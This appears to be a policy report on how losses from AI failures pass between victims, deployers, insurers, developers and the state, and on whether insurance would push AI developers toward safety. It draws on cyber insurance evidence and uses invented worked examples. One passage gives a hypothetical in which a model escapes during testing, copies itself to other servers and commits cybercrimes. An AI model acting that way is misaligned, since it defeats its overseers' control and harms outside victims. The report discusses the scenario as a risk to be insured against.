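# Who would pay for the harms of AI, and would paying lead them to demand safety

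## How the cost of an AI failure is passed from one institution to another

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems now answer customers, write software and advise doctors, and somebody has to pay when they go wrong. Air Canada had to honour a refund policy that its chatbot had made up, as Trout, Koyejo and colleagues recount in *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a report led by a company that sells AI insurance. Law firms have paid fines for citing court cases that do not exist. The parents of a 16-year-old who died by suicide have sued OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT. Their suit is one of a growing number, according to EconoFact's *Can Companies Insure Against AI’s Growing Risks?* (2026).

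A company has less reason to prevent accidents when it can pass their cost to someone else. Some people who work on AI policy therefore hope that the institutions left with the losses, such as insurers, hospitals and governments, will press AI companies to build safer systems. Others expect those institutions to protect themselves and pass the losses on again.

In this report, a *developer* is a company that builds AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. A *deployer*, such as Air Canada, is a business or public body that uses an AI system in its work or sells a product that runs on one.

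### The path of a loss

The victim of an AI failure bears the loss first, and much of it stays with them. Victims may not know that a system failed them, or may find that a lawsuit would cost more than it could bring in. For ordinary medical error, *Who Pays for Medical Errors?* (Mello, Studdert and colleagues, 2007) traced the cost of 465 injuries at 24 hospitals in Utah and Colorado in 1992. Of the patients injured by negligence (a failure to take reasonable care), 2.5 percent filed a claim. Other research cited in the paper suggests that about half of those who file such claims recover any money.

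A health insurer or a public health service pays the medical bills whoever was at fault, and disability programmes may replace some lost income. Private health cover is a form of *first-party insurance*, which pays for the policyholder's own loss. The hospital that caused an injury can earn money from treating it. Mello and colleagues worked out that many of the insurers in their sample paid by the day, so a longer stay meant a larger bill.

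Victims who do sue usually sue the deployer, because the deployer treated them or sold them something. NHS Resolution, which handles negligence claims against England's National Health Service, tells hospitals that a patient is far more likely to bring a claim against them than against the developer of an AI tool. Asked who is responsible, Brian Anderson, who runs the Coalition for Health AI, said, "Right now it's the health system" (Tanner, 2026, *The liability battle over medical AI is coming*).

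Most deployers carry *liability insurance*, which covers compensation the policyholder owes to others. The deployer pays a regular *premium* for the policy. When a claim arrives, the deployer pays the first part (the *deductible*), the insurer pays the rest up to the policy's *limit*, and the deployer pays anything above that. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) cites an estimate that liability insurers make 90 percent of all payments to tort victims, meaning people whom someone else has wrongfully harmed.

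An insurance policy's wording determines whether it covers an AI failure. An *exclusion* is a clause that removes a kind of loss from the policy, and some insurers have begun to write exclusions for AI. *Affirmative cover* explicitly includes AI losses. A policy with *silent cover* doesn't mention them, so the insurer may have to pay for a risk it never charged for.

Insurers buy their own insurance from *reinsurers*. Reinsurers worry most about *accumulation risk*, the chance that one cause produces many claims at once across an insurer's customers. If a thousand hospitals run the same model, they could all make the same mistake in the same week, which would rarely happen otherwise. Trout and colleagues estimate that over 80 percent of deployments depend on three model providers.

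The developer may also end up bearing the loss. The contract may require it to reimburse the deployer. If it does not, the deployer's insurer may use *subrogation*, its right to sue whoever caused the loss it paid for. The insurer's claim is no stronger than its customer's, so a contract that limits what a hospital can recover will generally limit what its insurer can recover too. NHS Resolution urges hospitals to make sure they have a clear way to recover losses from the manufacturer before they sign, but sellers of medical AI commonly ask for terms that disclaim responsibility for what their systems produce, according to the law firm ArentFox Schiff and the trade publication Physicians Practice (2026). In an Alabama lawsuit over a death that involved a screening tool for heart abnormalities, the software developer escaped liability because its licence left final medical decisions to doctors,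 as Bettelheim reports in *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes* (2026).

A developer that has to pay will turn to its own insurers. Trout, who works for the AI insurance seller that led *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, lists the policies that might cover the loss. Technology errors-and-omissions insurance might cover wrong information or a bug in code, and general liability insurance might cover bodily injury or property damage. Some cyber policies might pay if a badly built agent made a data breach worse, though this is unusual. A developer that cannot buy enough cover may set up a *captive*, an insurance company that it owns. A captive by itself does not pass the loss to anyone else, because the developer's own money funds it. A *mutual* spreads the loss among its policyholders, who own the insurer together.

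The developer's losses fall on its shareholders. EconoFact reported in May 2026 that AI companies were being sued before they had turned a profit and were trying to cover the costs with venture capital and insurance. Anthropic was reportedly putting some of its own funds toward a $1.5 billion copyright settlement. Shareholders can lose no more than they invested. If a court awards more than the company owns, the company is *judgment-proof*, and the threat of larger damages gives it no further reason to take care.

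The state bears whatever losses remain, sometimes because the law requires it. American nuclear power has a *backstop*, a government promise to pay losses above what private insurance covers. According to Trout and colleagues, private insurers cover about the first $500 million of losses from an accident, the nuclear companies together cover about the next $13 billion, and the government pays the rest. Even without such a promise, governments tend to step in after a disaster, and a public health service pays for patients' care from the start.

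### An invented example

Suppose a hospital group uses an AI system to triage patients, sorting them by urgency. The system ranks some urgent cases as routine, and the delays cause $100 million of harm. The case and its figures are invented.

Victims never claim $30 million of this, because they put the worse outcome down to bad luck or cannot find a lawyer. A public health payer spends $25 million on extra treatment and does not try to recover it. Victims claim the remaining $45 million from the hospital group, and win.

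The hospital group has a liability policy with a $1 million deductible and a $20 million limit above it. Of the $45 million loss, the group pays the first $1 million, its insurer pays the next $20 million, and the group pays the remaining $24 million. The insurer recovers $15 million from its reinsurer, so it bears $5 million itself. The hospital group then recovers $2 million from the developer, the most their contract allows, which reduces the group's share from $25 million to $23 million.

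Now run the same failure with one change: the policy has an AI exclusion. The insurer and reinsurer pay nothing.

| Who bears the loss | Policy covers the AI failure ($m) | Policy excludes it ($m) |
|---|---|---|
| Victims | 30 | 30 |
| Public health payer | 25 | 25 |
| Insurer | 5 | 0 |
| Reinsurer | 15 | 0 |
| Hospital group | 23 | 43 |
| Developer | 2 | 2 |
| Total | 100 | 100 |

The exclusion shifts $20 million of the cost to the hospital. The developer pays two cents of each dollar of harm with or without it. If another $5 million of testing by the developer would certainly have prevented the failure, that testing would have left society $95 million better off but the developer $3 million worse off, counting only its legal bill and not any customers it might lose.

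The cap binds only the parties that signed it, so patients could sue the developer directly, and a court could order the developer to pay much more than $2 million. Bettelheim reports that the American Medical Association has called for AI manufacturers and vendors to be held responsible when doctors use a tool as intended, and for the law to require AI companies to carry adequate liability insurance.

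The example probably overstates how much the hospital and its insurers would pay. Together they pay at least $43 million of the $100 million, while in the Utah and Colorado data, hospitals bore 22 percent of the cost of the injuries they caused, counting their malpractice premiums. Even 22 percent may be too high. Mello and colleagues put the cost of injuries at $2,013 per admission and the hospitals' part of it at $238, which is nearer 12 percent. The higher number seems to average the hospitals' individual shares, so that a hospital with few injuries counts as much as one with many. But their figures leave out the malpractice insurance that doctors bought for themselves, which would raise the providers' share. The share could also be higher for an AI failure, because lawyers may be more willing to take cases when one system fails hundreds of patients in the same way than when mistakes are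 scattered.

### Exposure and the power to demand safety

Two factors help predict whether an institution will make AI developers more careful. One is its *exposure*, the share of a loss it would have to pay. The other is its *power to demand safety*, its ability to make a developer take precautions by refusing, charging, suing, voting or regulating.

In the example, exposure to losses and the power to prevent them hardly overlap. The victims have the largest exposure under the first policy and almost no power, since they did not choose the triage system and most of them never learn its name. The hospital group has a large exposure and some power, because it can refuse to buy. The reinsurer can act only through the terms it sets for the insurer, which sets terms for the hospital, which signs the contract with the developer. The developer could fix the system immediately but has only $2 million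 at stake. Mello and colleagues noticed a similar mismatch in American medicine. They argued that the health insurers who paid for treatment had the main financial case for preventing injuries, so far as anyone had one, but the people who could change how a ward worked did not work for those insurers.

Once the hospital is insured, it has less reason to check the triage system, a tendency economists call *moral hazard*, but its insurer gains a reason to check it. Trout uses the term *net regulatory effect* for cases where insurers' efforts to prevent losses outweigh the moral hazard. The tools he lists for insurers include deductibles, premiums based on each customer's risk, monitoring, and refusing to insure anyone who doesn't meet a standard.

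Exposure and power produce pressure only if other conditions hold. The first is that the institution knows it bears the loss. A public payer can receive the bill for a stroke patient's longer stay without learning that software delayed the scan. Experts in Bettelheim's account warn that a triage system can also misjudge a case without the attending doctor's knowledge. Trout and colleagues think that many managers of insurance portfolios do not know how much AI risk they hold, because they have no data and do not ask. *From Control Boundary to Insurance Claim* (2026) finds that even after a loss has come to light, current practice cannot reliably reconstruct what an AI system did and then match the resulting loss to the insurance cover in place.

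The institution must also be able to tell safer developers from riskier ones. In another invented example, two triage systems would each cost an insurer $20 million if they failed, but one has a 1 percent chance of failing each year and the other has a 3 percent chance. Before the insurer adds its expenses and profit, a fair premium is the probability times the loss, which is $200,000 for a hospital that uses the safer system and $600,000 for one that uses the riskier system. A hospital saves $400,000 a year by choosing the safer system, and the safer developer can point to that saving when it sells. An insurer that cannot tell the systems apart, and expects equal numbers of each, charges every hospital $400,000, so the safer developer has no saving to point to. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives reasons to expect this difficulty with general-purpose AI: it is hard to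 trace a harm to a particular design choice, developers do not publish full information about how they manage risk, and responsibility is spread across developers, application builders, deployers and users.

Finally, an institution will demand safety only if that is cheaper than withdrawing. An insurer that can tell good systems from bad must still pay engineers to test them, and to test them again when the developer releases a new version. It can exclude AI failures by adding a paragraph to the policy, though it would lose premiums and perhaps customers. An exclusion is also harder to enforce than to write. Trout and colleagues point out that an insurer cannot in practice exclude failures of the underlying model unless somebody kept the logs needed to locate the fault. A hospital can withdraw by going back to nurses and paper, but it then loses whatever the system saved. A public health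 service has less choice, because it has to treat injured people whatever the cause.

Courts have a great deal of power and almost no exposure, because they mostly assign losses rather than carry them. EconoFact notes that a Florida jury found Tesla partly responsible for a fatal crash involving its Autopilot software and awarded the victims more than $240 million. Legislators can tell courts how to assign losses. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026) describes a 2026 Colorado law that divides liability between developers and deployers according to their relative fault in certain discrimination cases. *Acting with AI* (2026) distinguishes insurance, which concerns "who pays?", from liability law, which concerns "who is responsible and why?" In the hospital example, a judgment against the developer could raise its cost from $2 million to $40 million, and an insurer or a shareholder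 might then start to ask about its testing. But someone has to bring the case, and the people with the most to recover often do not know that they have one.

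## The case that insurers will push AI companies toward safety

Economists usually see insurance as a threat to safety because insured people have less reason to prevent losses, a problem known as moral hazard. The legal scholars Omri Ben-Shahar and Kyle Logue argued in *Outsourcing Regulation* (2012) that insurance often improves safety instead, because insurers know more about many dangers than their customers or the government do and can make money by reducing them.

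Supporters of this view argue that an insurer loses its own money when it misjudges a danger, whereas a government agency that writes a poor safety rule does not pay for the accidents that follow, and a court learns only what the two sides show it. Once an insurer has sold a policy, it keeps the money it saves by preventing losses. Competition adds to the pressure, since an insurer that finds a cheap precaution can require it, lower its premiums and take customers from its rivals.

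Trout, in a 2025 review of the debate, gives several reasons why insurers reduce risk even though nobody buys insurance against a danger that has gone away. Lower risk allows lower premiums, which bring in new customers. Large companies often buy insurance partly for the safety advice that comes with it. Steadier losses also let an insurer keep less capital in reserve.

### What an insurer can do

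The premium is an insurer's most basic tool. When careful customers pay less, each customer can see what a precaution is worth and decide whether to take it. In a shorter version of their article, published by the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, Ben-Shahar and Logue compare such a premium to a tax equal to the harm an activity is likely to cause. They prefer it to a uniform rule because customers who can take a precaution cheaply will do so, and the rest will pay the higher premium instead.

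Deductibles also reward care, and inspections let insurers see what their customers do. Pollution insurers, for example, send engineers to check how a company builds its landfill and disposes of waste. An insurer can make a precaution a condition of cover, as cyber insurers do with a second identity check at login. It can also refuse to insure a company at all, or refuse to pay a claim if the customer lied on its application. Some insurers try to reduce risk well beyond their own customers, as American car insurers did when they lobbied for laws requiring airbags and still do by funding an institute that crash-tests new cars.

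Most of these tools have a plausible use in AI. Trout suggests that insurers could require protection against prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in the material an AI system reads. In *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* (2026), he points out that testers can cheaply attack a live AI system to see how it fails, which they cannot do with a nuclear power plant. Insurers could also specify what counts as reasonable care, the standard in negligence law. Until a court rules, a developer may not know what that standard requires for a new kind of model. Ben-Shahar and Logue observe that liability insurers often turn such vague standards into specific instructions.

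Whether insurers push for safety depends largely on whom the law holds liable. Ben-Shahar and Logue think liability insurers can do far more about dangerous products than health insurers can. A health insurer rarely knows which products its members use, while a manufacturer's liability insurer asks how the company designs and inspects what it sells. In the invented hospital case, though, the developer owed only $2 million of the $100 million in harm, so its insurer would have had little reason to inspect the triage system.

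### Insurance as a way to win customers

The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), the insurance seller that led *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, makes a commercial version of the argument. *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure*, which Trout wrote with AIUC co-founders Rajiv Dattani and Rune Kvist, argues that large companies hesitate to buy AI products from young firms they don't know. Insurance reassures these buyers, so a young firm needs a policy to win the contract, and it has to install the safeguards the insurer demands to get the policy. According to Fortune (2025), Kvist was Anthropic's first product and sales hire. Dattani led work on insurance at the consultancy McKinsey and was chief operating officer of METR, a non-profit that tests AI models.

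The main example is copyright. In 2023, Adobe, Microsoft and OpenAI all promised to protect business customers against copyright claims over what their AI tools produced, and sellers soon had to offer such promises. This is good evidence that customers value protection and that competitors copy it, but weaker evidence about safety. The AI companies made these promises without an insurer setting conditions, and a company can promise to pay for a lawsuit without changing its model.

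AIUC would gain if more people believed this argument, and its founders disclose their positions at the end of the piece. Trout says that he finished the research for his 2025 article before joining AIUC and that the company did not fund it. The Centre for the Governance of AI and the Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative supported the work.

### Trout's model

Trout's article is more cautious than the sales argument. It starts from the *efficient level of care*, the point at which another dollar spent on precautions would prevent exactly a dollar of expected harm. A perfectly informed company that had to pay for all the harm it caused would choose this level. Real companies often fall below it, for reasons Trout calls *distortions*. Buying insurance lowers their care further through moral hazard, so insurance has a net regulatory effect only if the insurer's efforts raise care by more than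 moral hazard lowers it.

Insurance therefore cannot improve a company that already takes efficient care, so the case for it depends on how far AI developers fall short. Trout does not try to measure this. He looks instead for distortions among frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable models.

The best-known distortion is that a company may be judgment-proof. Trout expected this to be the main problem in AI but concluded that it isn't. Using figures from mid-2025, he judged that a $20 billion court award could bankrupt many AI start-ups but was very unlikely to bankrupt Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta or Amazon. He also has the intuition that the heads of OpenAI and xAI would not behave much differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion in cash for accidents. This leads him to look for other causes.

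Trout gives the most weight to competition. Developers will pay for safety work that also improves a product, such as stopping a chatbot from inventing facts, because it wins customers. Work on preventing rare disasters does not. A start-up that is quickly spending its investors' money also has more reason to fear falling behind than to fear a lawsuit that will probably never come. As evidence, Trout cites press reports that leading companies rushed their tests for dangerous capabilities or ran them only after releasing a model, and a survey in which 70 percent of machine-learning experts wanted safety research to have higher priority.

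Rivals can also copy safety research, so a company that pays the full cost of a new technique gets only part of the benefit. One company's accident can hurt its rivals' reputations too. After the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, the public and regulators turned against the whole American nuclear industry. A careless AI developer could likewise do most of its damage to its competitors' businesses, and each company would like the others to pay for preventing that.

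Trout also thinks that founders are overconfident, and that the company racing hardest to build a powerful system is likely to be the one that most underestimates the danger. Finally, developers may expect the government to rescue them if their industry becomes important enough. He notes that this expectation is in tension with the fear of another Three Mile Island, since a government that punishes an industry after a disaster is less likely to bail it out.

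An insurer avoids most of these problems. It doesn't care which of its customers wins the race. If it covers several developers, it benefits when all of them adopt the same safety technique, so copying no longer discourages the research. Regulators also require insurers to plan for rare disasters. Under European rules, for example, insurers must hold enough capital to survive all but the worst year in 200.

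### A $50 million precaution

In an invented example, a judgment-proof developer's model has a 2 percent chance each year of causing $10 billion of harm to other people. A precaution costing $50 million a year would cut the chance to 1 percent, and the expected harm would fall from $200 million a year to $100 million. Society would avoid $100 million a year in expected harm by spending $50 million.

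The developer has only $1 billion in assets and cannot lose more than that. Spending $50 million would reduce its own expected loss by only $10 million, from $20 million to $10 million, so it declines.

Now suppose the law requires the developer to carry a $10 billion policy, and the insurer can see whether the developer has taken the precaution. Leaving aside the insurer's expenses and profit, the premium is $200 million without the precaution and $100 million with it. Spending $50 million on the precaution therefore saves the developer $100 million in premiums.

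A smaller policy does not have this effect. If the policy pays only the first $1 billion, the precaution lowers the premium by $10 million. The developer could still lose its own $1 billion to the rest of the harm, so the precaution saves it another $10 million, as before. The total saving of $20 million is less than the precaution costs. In this example, the policy would have to cover more than $4 billion for the precaution to pay for itself.

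A $10 billion policy also fails to encourage safety if the premium doesn't depend on how safe the developer is, because taking precautions then saves the developer nothing.

| Insurance | What the precaution saves the developer each year | Does it pay for itself at $50 million? |
|---|---|---|
| None | $10 million | No |
| $10 billion policy, premium depends on safety | $100 million | Yes |
| $1 billion policy, premium depends on safety | $20 million | No |
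| $10 billion policy, premium ignores safety | $0 | No |

The last row shows moral hazard, because the developer has less reason to take care than it had without insurance. An insurer could avoid this by requiring the precaution as a condition of cover, even if it did not know how to price that precaution. Trout also argues that crude premiums do some good. Insurers can easily see how large a company is and how widely it has deployed its systems. A premium based on those facts would not reward the precaution, but would make the developer pay more as it put more people at risk, and might persuade it to expand more slowly.

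The example covers only the distortion that Trout considers least important for the largest companies. A developer with $100 billion of assets would have to pay for all the harm itself, so the precaution would save it $100 million even without insurance. But it might still decline the precaution if its managers are overconfident. If they believe the precaution would cut the yearly chance of disaster from 0.2 percent to 0.1 percent, they will think it saves only $10 million. An insurer that believes the precaution would cut the chance from 2 percent to 1 percent would offer them a $100 million discount, which they would value whatever they thought of the risk.

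Distortions caused by competition are harder to correct with a discount. Suppose the precaution also delays a new model by a month, and the developer expects to lose $500 million of sales to a rival. Society loses little when customers buy from someone else, but the developer would give up a $100 million saving to keep those sales. Trout concedes that accurate premiums alone would not fix this distortion, because the company would face the same trade-off as before. He relies on insurers to set a minimum standard for every developer they cover, so that no company gains by skipping the precaution.

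### Why large disasters matter most

Trout expects insurance to help most with *catastrophic non-product accidents*, meaning rare disasters whose victims are not the company's customers. His example is a model that escapes during testing, copies itself to other servers and commits several major cybercrimes. He expects insurance to help much less with ordinary product failures, such as a chatbot that gives a customer bad advice.

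Most of the difference comes from customers, who can complain, warn others and stop paying when they get bad advice. That gives the developer a reason to fix the problem whether or not it has insurance. The victims of an escaped model may never have been customers of its developer. The size of the loss also matters. An insurer selling thousands of small policies can wait to see which customers make claims, but waiting is too risky when a single loss could be several billion dollars. Insurance professionals told Trout that policies with limits above roughly $100 million get a disproportionate share of an insurer's attention.

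This conclusion gives little support to his employer's sales argument. Trout writes that the AI policies sold so far, including AIUC's, cover only small and medium product accidents. He thinks they are useful because business customers often cannot judge an AI system themselves and can learn something from an insurer's willingness to cover it. But he thinks it is too early to tell whether the policies make anyone more careful.

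Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, also wants insurers to police harm to outsiders. *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* (Weil 2026) compares insurers with the private auditors that AI developers would choose and pay under several American bills. An insurer has reason to be strict because it has to pay the claims if it is too lenient. An auditor that depends on developers for repeat business has reason to be lenient, as credit-rating agencies were before the 2008 financial crisis.

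But Weil argues that if a disaster would cost more than the insurer owns, the insurer is judgment-proof as well, and has no more at stake than an auditor. The covid-19 pandemic cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion, far more than any private insurer could pay. So the argument is strongest for disasters that are large and rare enough for developers to neglect but small enough for an insurer to cover.

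Weil expects some of the benefit to extend to larger disasters, because many precautions against everyday harms also help prevent disasters. Better security against model theft, for instance, could prevent a costly crime or a much worse one. But the overlap is unlikely to be complete. A safeguard that stops a model from helping someone build a biological weapon may prevent very few everyday claims, so an insurer that covers only those claims would have little reason to pay for it or demand it.

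### Why Trout thinks it will take a law

In the example, the developer buys the $10 billion policy only because the law requires it. Its expected loss without insurance is $20 million a year, while the policy and the precaution together would cost it $150 million. The richer developer with overconfident managers would also refuse to buy the policy voluntarily, since they would value the cover at $20 million and the insurer would charge at least $100 million.

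Insurers may not want to sell such a policy either. Trout expects most of them to exclude AI catastrophes, or to charge more than a tenth of the policy's limit each year, because they have almost no past losses or court decisions to guide them. The largest developers could set up captives, which are insurers they own, but this would do nothing about overconfidence or the race for customers because each developer would be supervising itself.

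Trout therefore concludes that the potential he finds "won't be realized without a carefully engineered intervention". He proposes a law that would make a few leading developers insure against specified catastrophes. He would prefer them to form a mutual insurer, which could set common standards and share the cost of safety research. The developers could do this without waiting for a law. The companies that ran America's nuclear plants had similar reasons to cooperate, but they didn't form the mutual that Trout takes as his model until after the accident at Three Mile Island.

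## The case that insurers will protect themselves instead

An insurer can reduce what it pays out without making anyone safer. In *The Limits of Regulation by Insurance* (2022), the insurance law scholars Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz argued that people overestimate how much insurers can do for safety. They were disputing a view that Ben-Shahar and Logue had put forward ten years earlier. Schwarcz and the cybersecurity scholar Josephine Wolff applied the argument to AI in an August 2025 paper, which they condensed into *Why Liability and Insurance Won’t Save AI* (2025) and *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (2025). Their main evidence comes from cyber insurance, which covers companies against data breaches and other attacks on their computers.

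Abraham and Schwarcz object that optimists compare insurance that requires precautions with insurance that doesn't, rather than with no insurance at all. Suppose 100 companies suffer 10 break-ins a year without insurance. With insurance that has no conditions, they grow careless and suffer 14. With an insurer that insists on precautions, they suffer 11. The precautions prevent three break-ins, but the companies still suffer one more than they did without insurance. Abraham and Schwarcz call this damage control. Trout accepts their test, since his "net regulatory effect" requires fewer than 10 break-ins.

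They also give insurers no credit for deductibles, which they see as only the uninsured part of the loss. Trout finds this misleading, because even a small deductible can have a disproportionately large effect on behaviour.

### Withdrawing is cheaper than preventing

An insurer that fears a risk can charge more, lower its limits or exclude the risk, all without knowing how to prevent an accident. Schwarcz and Wolff report that many cyber insurers exclude state-sponsored attacks and attacks on critical infrastructure, and strictly limit how much cyber cover they sell.

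Home insurers have responded to climate change in much the same way. According to *Collective Coverage* (Schwarcz 2026), they often raise prices or withdraw coverage even when owners have protected their houses. In August 2023, only 14 of the 102 regulated home insurers in California gave discounts for protecting an individual property against wildfire. The paper also cites a 2022 statement by the state's insurance department that insurers with 40 percent of the market gave discounts, up from 7 percent in 2019, so the count may understate the change. But Schwarcz thinks insurers rarely offer meaningful discounts unless state law requires it. One reason is that nearly all home policies last a year, while a fireproof roof lasts for decades.

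Trout barely disputes this premise, but he thinks an insurer forced to cover a very large loss will work hard on prevention because it has few other ways to protect its money.

### Why few insurers want to be the strict one

Abraham and Schwarcz also argue that competition makes prevention a poor investment for insurers. In a made-up example, an insurer expects $10,000 a year in claims from a client and charges that much. It spends $8,000 on fixing the client's security, which cuts expected claims to $5,000 a year. After one year, it has recovered only $5,000 of the $8,000. At renewal, a rival that spent nothing offers to cover the safer client for $5,000. The first insurer must match that price or lose the client, and either way it never recovers the remaining $3,000. It loses money on a repair that would prevent $25,000 of losses over five years.

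This argument works only if the rival can see that the client has become safer, which conflicts with the sceptics' other claim that insurers mostly can't see such things. A rival that prices by revenue and industry would go on quoting $10,000, so the first insurer could keep the client at $9,000 and recover its money. If everyone can see the improvement, the client has a good reason to pay for the repair itself. The argument is stronger for general research into which precautions work, because an insurer that discovers a good precaution has to tell its customers about it, and competitors will soon hear.

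Customers can also shop around for an insurer that asks fewer questions. For *Does insurance have a future in governing cybersecurity?*, Woods and Moore interviewed nine underwriters (the people who decide whom to insure and on what terms) in the Lloyd's of London market. The paper describes a "race-to-the-bottom" in which brokers, who find cover for companies, steer applicants to the insurers with the easiest applications. A broker usually earns a percentage of the premium, so a cheaper policy with more security conditions would reduce the broker's pay.

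Careful companies ought to resist this, because they help pay for careless companies' losses when an insurer cannot tell the two apart. Woods and Moore suggest that careful companies look for an insurer that inspects them thoroughly, but for about two decades too few did so. Woods writes in *A Turning Point for Cyber Insurance* that buyers and brokers sought out the lowest standards and prices, which kept well-informed insurers from using what they knew.

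Insurers could escape the race by agreeing on a common standard, as the payment card industry did for shops that handle card numbers. Woods and Moore think this would probably break competition law. Trout points out in his reply to Schwarcz and Wolff that an American statute exempts insurers from much of federal antitrust law, but not from the ban on boycotts. A joint refusal to insure anyone who failed the standard might come close to a boycott.

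### What cyber insurers asked of their customers

Cyber insurance once raised much the same hopes as AI insurance does now. In 2001 the security writer Bruce Schneier predicted that insurers would give discounts to companies that replaced an insecure version of Windows with a more secure version of Linux. In October 2012 the US Department of Homeland Security gathered experts to work out how to help the cyber insurance market grow. According to Schwarcz and Wolff, officials expected insurers to learn from past claims which defences worked, reward companies that used them, and update their demands every year, much faster than a government could.

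Woods and Moore compared these hopes with what insurers actually did, using their interviews and several earlier studies. One of those studies examined 235 filings with American regulators and found that 45 percent of the pricing formulas did not include security. Application forms had questions about security, but a study of 44 forms found that they collected only very basic information about a company's technology. For larger clients, brokers often pushed underwriters to replace the form with a meeting or a phone call, and some questions went unanswered.

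The discounts were small. One underwriter said, "it is not like a 10% discount if you take good logs". Most security measures cost far more than they saved in premiums, so a discount could change only a decision that was already close. Policies also rarely required companies to keep up their defences after buying cover. One insurer, Columbia Casualty, did refuse to pay a hospital operator that had left factory settings and outdated software in place, contrary to what it had said about its security on its application. People in the trade widely thought that the hospital's side should have negotiated the terms the insurer relied on out of the contract.

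Schwarcz and Wolff find similar results in 2025. Insurers still rely mainly on long questionnaires, and a company may honestly answer that it encrypts its data when it does so badly, or that it requires a second identity check at login (multi-factor authentication) when it has forgotten some old accounts. Most insurers therefore set premiums by revenue and industry, so a company that spends heavily on security may pay the same as a careless competitor.

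Insurers also had little evidence about which measures to demand. The law did not require companies to report most attacks, and many kept quiet to protect their reputations. *Entity-Specific Cyber Risk Assessment using InsurTech Empowered Risk Factors* (2025) still lists the shortage of data as a barrier to pricing. Some insurers seemed to learn little even from the attacks they knew about. Woods and Moore cite a 2017 survey of 395 insurance professionals in which 45 percent said that large attacks such as WannaCry, which had locked computers around the world that year, had no effect on how they judged applicants.

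Schneier later recommended Woods and Moore's paper and, in *On Cybersecurity Insurance*, quoted its conclusion that cyber insurance "appears to be a weak form of governance at present". That is a fair reading of the evidence, but Woods and Moore studied what insurers asked for and offered. They did not compare the security of insured companies with that of similar uninsured companies, which Abraham and Schwarcz's test requires.

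Mathematical models differ on whether cyber insurance improves security, depending on what they assume about buyers. *Cyber Insurance for Cyber Resilience* (2023) cites three papers in which a cyber insurance market lowers the security of connected computer systems, even though each buyer saves money. It also cites a later model in which buying insurance leads companies to invest more in security if they perceive the risk in a particular way.

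### The ransomware losses

Ransomware is software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays. Ransomware claims rose sharply in 2019 and 2020, which surprised insurers. Schwarcz and Wolff report that premiums doubled or tripled for many customers, and they treat the episode as proof of how little insurers understood the risk they were covering.

Trout takes a more favorable view of the same history. He looks at the *loss ratio*, the share of premiums that insurers pay out in claims, which they usually aim to keep between 40 and 60 percent. In 2017 the NotPetya attack cost insurers about $3 billion, but the loss ratio for cyber insurance that year was only 32.4 percent. The ratio jumped in 2020 and 2021 and has since fallen. Trout blames the jump on the covid-19 pandemic, which few people had foreseen. But Schwarcz and Wolff date the start of the rise in claims to 2019, so the pandemic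 can't explain all of it.

A normal loss ratio is also weak evidence of safety. An insurer that collects $100 million and pays $80 million in claims has a loss ratio of 80 percent. If it doubles its prices and keeps its customers, the ratio falls to 40 percent even if there are as many attacks as before. Schwarcz and Wolff accept that crude prices can keep insurers solvent, but they object that such prices give customers no reason to improve.

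Differences between insurers are more informative. Trout and colleagues compared the loss ratios of the 20 largest cyber insurance groups from 2018 to 2024. The best quarter consistently had ratios more than 20 percent lower than the market's. Trout and colleagues argue that accurate pricing cannot explain so large a gap, and that the best insurers must also have chosen customers well, required security measures and given useful advice. But the best quarter is only five groups, and any five chosen for their low loss ratios will beat the average, partly through luck. Choosing careful customers also does not reduce the risk from careless ones, who buy from another insurer or go without. Beazley and Corvus, two specialist insurers known for their security services, also report low loss ratios, which somewhat supports Trout and colleagues' argument.

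The losses did change what insurers could ask for. The underwriters Woods and Moore interviewed had wanted cover to become scarcer so that they could "start asking tougher questions". Ransomware made cover scarcer and, Woods writes, made room for insurers who could price risk accurately and push customers toward better security.

Multi-factor authentication is the usual example of a safeguard that insurers have pushed customers to adopt. In a January 2026 reply to Schwarcz and Wolff, published by the Institute for Law & AI, Trout, who works for the insurance seller AIUC, says that cyber insurers now agree on requiring it, along with software that watches a company's machines for intruders. He says they also scan customers' systems continuously, partly through deals with cloud providers, rather than relying only on an annual questionnaire. Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become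 AI Safety Champions* likewise credits nervous insurers with making multi-factor authentication standard.

Insurers probably deserve some of this credit, though it is hard to say how much. Companies that had watched ransomware shut down their competitors had their own reasons to protect their logins. Schwarcz and Wolff accept that insurers often require multi-factor authentication, but doubt that insurers can tell whether customers have set it up properly. CSIS, a Washington think tank, supports their doubt in *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, which says that the cyber market took about 20 years to mature and never built the means to verify such security measures. The scanning Trout describes may well be limited to the few large insurers that he says have invested in modelling and prevention, while much of the market still relies on forms.

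### When lawyers control the investigation

A liability insurer can save money by making its customer harder to sue. Cyber insurers had this incentive from the start. A 2015 study that Schwarcz and Wolff cite found that the average legal bill after a data breach was $1.07 million, more than the $990,000 companies spent detecting and investigating it.

Insurers therefore often supply a lawyer to oversee the investigation. The lawyer may not want anyone to write down which safeguards were missing, because the victims could use that record in court. This protects the customer from a judgment, but the insurer's own files may then not show which defences failed. Trout agrees that this happens and calls it a "dark pattern". He writes that the lawyers have sometimes stopped outside investigators from sharing their findings even with the company that was attacked.

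He also argues that a single insurer covering the whole industry could reduce its payouts by keeping the industry's usual safety practices undemanding. Courts in negligence cases tend to compare a company's conduct with those practices, so a new safety technique might make every customer that had not adopted it easier to sue. Such an insurer would bring the worst companies up to the usual standard but would have little reason to raise it. This is a problem for Trout, who wants one mutual to insure all the leading AI developers. He would address it through strict liability, under which a developer pays for the harm whether or not it was careless, and through laws that require companies to disclose incidents.

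Schwarcz and Wolff also want compulsory reporting, but they think trusting insurers delayed it. In 2002, California required companies to disclose breaches of personal data. A federal law requiring reports of a wider range of attacks on critical infrastructure came only in 2022, after officials had spent years hoping that insurers would collect the data.

### How far the comparison fits AI

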